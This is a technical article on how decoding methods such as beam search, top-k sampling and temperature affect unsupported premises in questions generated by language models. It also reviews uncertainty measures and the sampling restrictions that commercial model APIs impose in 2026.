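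How much the method helps depends on the automatic measure. It scored far higher than beam search for both models on a measure that compares summary sentences with the article. On another, which generates questions and compares answers, the two methods were almost level for Llama 2, and beam search was clearly ahead for Mistral. Ranking whole samples by probability, which had worked so well for GPT2-small, was about level with beam search for Llama 2 and slightly behind it for Mistral.

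Agreement can also be used to flag suspect text rather than to choose the text. *Consistency Is the Key* compares a text's key facts with versions regenerated by a model. It also flags a matching fact if the model's five most probable tokens had nearly equal probabilities, which catches some answers that match by luck. With Llama 3.1 8B, this second check raised a detection score with a maximum of 1 from 0.66 to 0.73 on one set of questions and from 0.56 to 0.66 on another. With Qwen2.5 7B, the gains were only 0.01 and 0.03.

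Random samples are not the only candidates worth comparing. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, point out that they are often identical when the answer is short. For answers of two to four tokens, 30% to 50% of ten samples were duplicates. Beam search always produces ten different candidates and also supplies their probabilities. Fadeeva and colleagues measure how far these candidates differ in meaning from the model's chosen answer, giving more weight to the probable ones:

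uncertainty = Σ wᵢ × (1 – similarity of candidate *i* to the answer)

The weight wᵢ is the candidate's probability divided by the total for all ten. Without the weights, a very unlikely candidate would count as much as the most probable one.

The test compared beam candidates with random samples on six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and six sets of questions, some with a source text. Each method's score measured how well it ranked bad answers ahead of good ones for rejection, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Beam candidates scored higher than random samples for all six models, by margins of 0.001 to 0.046. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose from 0.505 with random samples to 0.543 with beam candidates.

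Beam search returns the same text on every run, but its rejected candidates can show uncertainty that the returned text does not. The advantage of using these candidates over random samples disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more, where random samples are seldom identical. The method suits the answer in a QA pair better than the question. A typical question is long enough for random samples to differ, while ten beam candidates may differ only in wording and all contain the same false premise.

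## Current language models: settings in use and errors that remain

Most of the remedies above require a developer to choose the decoding method or read the model's token probabilities. Developers can't do either with many leading commercial models of late 2026. They send a prompt to the company that runs the model, and the company chooses the decoding method.

### Settings that developers can still change

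Anthropic has gradually restricted the sampling settings of its Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 accept either a temperature or a top-p value but not both, according to AWS's *Request and Response*. Opus 4.7, which Effloow Lab dates to 16 April 2026, returns an error for requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, and Anthropic kept this rule for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that the same three settings can cause errors on Haiku 5.5, launched on 7 October. For the newest models, launched on 9 November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* advises programmers to omit all three.

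Some older Claude models still accept these values. Sonnet 4.6 evidently does, since a release note of 3 November mentions requests that set them on that model. But older models are eventually retired, and Anthropic scheduled Sonnet 4.5 to be retired from its own service on 30 November 2026.

Google's models have changed in a similar way. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* includes a sample request for Gemini 3.5 Flash that sets temperature, top-p and top-k. Starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, released in July 2026, Google ignores all three settings, and it plans to return an error for them in later generations. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* states that custom frequency and presence penalties, which make words less likely to recur, already cause an error.

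OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove the temperature and top-p settings unless they have turned reasoning off. They can turn reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not for GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, whose lowest reasoning level is "low" (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*).

None of these documents lists a beam size setting. Comparing top-k sampling with beam search therefore requires a model with downloadable weights, which researchers can run on their own computers with any decoding method.

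### What the defaults do

A default setting can leave nearly the whole vocabulary available. On the older Claude models that AWS describes, top-p is 0.999 by default and top-k is off. In the bridge example, where the model gives the correct year a probability of 0.70, these defaults at a temperature of 1 would produce something other than the correct year about 30% of the time. Top-k sampling with k = 10 would do so 28% of the time, so the defaults are only slightly riskier, though they offer no real protection against this error.

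Gemini models that accept a temperature take values from 0 to 2, with a default of 1. According to Google Cloud, a temperature of 0 always selects the most probable token, but outputs can still vary somewhat between runs. A likely cause is rounding, which can change the order of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. Getting two different questions at a temperature of 0 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the program ignored the setting.

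### Advice against low temperatures

The standard advice for factual tasks used to be a low temperature, because it makes unlikely words rarer. But Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning.

Google Cloud's general advice on temperature also fits the theory, which predicts that methods favouring probable text will tend to produce stock text, short text and repetition. Google suggests a higher temperature when responses are too generic or too short, and a temperature of at least 0.1 when the output never ends. It publishes no error counts with this advice, so the advice doesn't show how often these faults occur.

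A temperature of 0.1 would end only some loops. It raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling. Suppose the token that continues the loop has a probability of 0.50 and the best alternative has 0.40. The chance of choosing the alternative is then

0.40¹⁰ / (0.50¹⁰ + 0.40¹⁰) ≈ 10%

If the loop has one such step, it lasts about ten rounds on average. But if the two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, the chance of leaving is about one in 3.5 billion. Repetition makes the repeated text more probable, so a long loop is usually closer to the second case.

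Pipis and colleagues found that open reasoning models often get stuck repeating the same text at low temperatures, though larger models do so less. Raising the temperature reduced this looping but left the reasoning much longer than necessary, so they consider it a stopgap.

A model that gets stuck in a loop while reasoning can fail to generate a question. Anthropic counts reasoning tokens towards the maximum length of a response, so a request with a small limit can end before the model starts its visible answer.

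### Reasoning changes what a search would find

The calculations so far assume that the model writes the question directly. A reasoning model first writes a longer text in which it may consider several questions and check them against the passage. If *r* is this reasoning and *q* the final question, the question's probability is

P(q | s) = Σ P(r | s) × P(q | s, r), summed over all possible reasoning texts

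Beam search over the whole output looks for the most probable combination of reasoning and question. This may not include the most probable question.

For example, a model might have only four possible reasoning texts for the flood passage, which gives a date but no deaths. One has a probability of 0.40 and always leads to "How many people died in the flood?" The other three have 0.20 each and always lead to the same question about the date. The date question has a total probability of 0.60, but a perfect search over whole outputs returns the question about deaths, because no other pairing of reasoning text and question has a probability as high as 0.40.

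Sampling returns the unsupported question 40% of the time. A developer who samples nine outputs and keeps the most common question keeps the date question 73% of the time. The supported questions were not chosen in the original flood example because they differed in wording, whereas here they are not chosen because there are several ways to reach the same question.

Using beam search for the final question alone would only partly avoid this problem. The program would still have to sample or search for the reasoning first, and a detail invented in that step could make an unsupported question the most probable one. But if the reasoning includes the fact that the death toll is missing, the unsupported question can become improbable under both methods.

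Effloow Lab describes effort levels, which control how much Claude reasons, as the replacement for sampling settings. Developers can't assume that high effort has the same effect as a low temperature, because more effort gives the model more room to check the passage, while a lower temperature makes it choose probable words more often.

### Remedies that no longer work everywhere

When a GPT-6 model reasons, OpenAI requires programmers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for log-probabilities. This rules out several remedies on GPT-6 Astra. Shakeri and colleagues' filter needs the probability of each answer, Fadeeva and colleagues' measure of uncertainty needs the probability of each beam candidate, and Xiao and Wang's penalty needs full access to several copies of a model.

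Anthropic and Google have also blocked prefilling on their newest models. With prefilling, a developer writes the first words of the response and the model continues from there. A developer could have used it for a rough version of delayed beam search, by picking the first word of a question at random and letting the model complete the question at a low temperature. Gemini 3 models no longer support the setting for the number of candidates per request, so a developer who wants ten has to send ten requests or ask for all ten in one response.

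Round-trip filtering still works, because it needs only the text of the question and a second model. So does comparing samples. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, recommend estimating uncertainty from several outputs when a company doesn't reveal the model's probabilities. Their measure is semantic entropy, the spread of the answers over different meanings. If four of five answers agree and one contradicts them, the entropy is

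–(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.50

If all five samples agree, the entropy is zero. But when a model gives a different answer one time in ten, that answer appears in none of the five samples 59% of the time. If a model makes an error with high certainty, the entropy stays low no matter how many samples the program draws.

Pesaranghader and Li warn that too much randomness in sampling inflates the entropy and too little hides real inconsistencies, so the temperature or top-p value needs tuning. If a model's temperature and top-p are fixed, a developer can tune only the number of samples, the prompt and the threshold for rejecting an answer.

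An open model can also calculate the probability of a text that a closed model wrote. Pesaranghader and Li point out that this measures the open model's uncertainty, which can differ from the closed model's. The difference may help when checking QA pairs, because Tan and colleagues found that one model often doesn't share another's consistent errors. An open model given the passage could therefore assign a low probability to an answer that the closed model generated with high confidence.

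Google recommends that developers who want more consistent output put explicit rules in the system instruction, the part of a prompt that governs the whole exchange. Such a rule changes the model's probabilities, so it can help with any decoding method. Suppose the instruction "ask only about events that the passage states" lowers the probability of the question about flood deaths from 0.40 to 0.10, and the four date questions from the original example split the rest equally, at 0.225 each. Sampling then returns the unsupported question 10% of the time, while an ideal search never returns it because each date question is more probable.

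### Less variety to choose from

The choice of decoding method should matter less if a model puts most of its probability on a few outputs. Training after pretraining seems to push models in that direction, and one sign of this is that Zhu and colleagues' instruction-trained model produced less varied output.

OpenAI notes that GPT-6 Astra may use recurring phrases across sessions. Each session is decoded separately, so a phrase that keeps returning must have a fairly high probability in many contexts. Such phrases resemble the stock text that beam search produces. OpenAI doesn't say how often they occur, and its remark is about writing style. A recurring phrase can still be entirely faithful to a passage.

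Instruction training may also have made a better search less likely to return an empty response. In tests by Yoshida and colleagues, the most probable response was empty far less often for the versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions than for the original.

The effect on unsupported content depends on which outputs become more probable. If a model's most probable complete question for a passage has probability P, an ideal search always returns that question, and sampling from the full distribution returns it with probability P. The two methods' error rates on that passage can therefore differ by at most 1 – P. If P is 0.90, the difference is at most ten percentage points.

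This limit applies to both good and bad questions. If the dominant question asks about the flood's date, beam search is always right and sampling is right at least 90% of the time, but if it asks about deaths, they are wrong at those same rates. The methods agree more as P rises, but they may agree on an unsupported question.

For long questions, P is usually small because many wordings are possible, so the limit allows almost any difference. It is easier to see when probability is concentrated on one output if the answers are short. A developer who gets the same answer in 19 of 20 separate runs has good reason to think that another decoding method would seldom change it, but this agreement is not evidence that the answer is correct.

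### The missing comparison

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare top-k sampling with beam search for question generation. Lamba and colleagues list decoding strategies among the causes of hallucination in their 2026 survey but don't measure how much each cause contributes. The newest comparisons that count unsupported content under different decoding methods use image descriptions generated by a 2023 model.

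No published study seems to compare decoding settings by having people count unsupported premises in questions from the latest Claude, Gemini or GPT models. The newest model with human ratings in QGEval is GPT-4 from late 2023. Newer models are probably better than the weaker systems in QGEval, but that doesn't show how many of their remaining errors come from random sampling.

Such a comparison would also need to be larger than the older ones. QGEval has 200 questions from each source. If one method produced unsupported premises in 2% of questions and another in 3%, samples of 200 would contain about four and six errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a study would need about 3,800 questions per method for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the rates were 20% and 40%, about 80 questions per method would be enough.

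Automatic judges could make a study of that size affordable, but their mistakes matter more when unsupported questions are rare. Suppose a judge flags every unsupported question but also 5% of faithful ones. If the true rates of unsupported questions were 2% and 3%, the measured rates would be 6.9% and 7.9%. Most of the flagged questions would be faithful, so people would still have to check them.

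### Why everyday use can't settle the question

Companies and teachers who regularly generate questions could compare error counts from before and after an upgrade, but an upgrade changes several things at once. Suppose a quiz company using Claude Haiku 4.5 at a temperature of 0.2 finds unsupported premises in 6% of its questions, and the share falls to 3% after it moves to Haiku 5.5 (both figures are made up). The model is different, the company can no longer count on being able to set the temperature, reasoning is now on by default, and any prefilled text in the old prompts may have to be removed. Any or all of these changes could have lowered the rate.

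OpenAI's restrictions make it hard to separate the effects of reasoning and temperature, even in a planned test. With GPT-6 Luna, developers can vary the temperature only while reasoning is off, because turning it on fixes the settings. They can't combine reasoning with a low temperature, so if reasoning reduces errors, they can't test whether a low temperature would reduce them further.

A temperature test on Gemini 3.6 Flash could be misleading because the service ignores the temperature setting without returning an error. A developer could request 1,000 questions at a temperature of 0 and 1,000 at a temperature of 1, find the same error rate, and conclude that temperature doesn't matter, even though both sets were generated with identical settings.

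User complaints also cover only the errors that people notice. A reader is likely to report a question about an arrest that never happened. But the question about the age of the people who died in the listeria outbreak sounds reasonable, and a reader who hasn't checked it against the news story has no reason to complain. If one decoding method produces odd errors and another produces plausible ones, complaints will make the second look more faithful even when both make the same number of errors.
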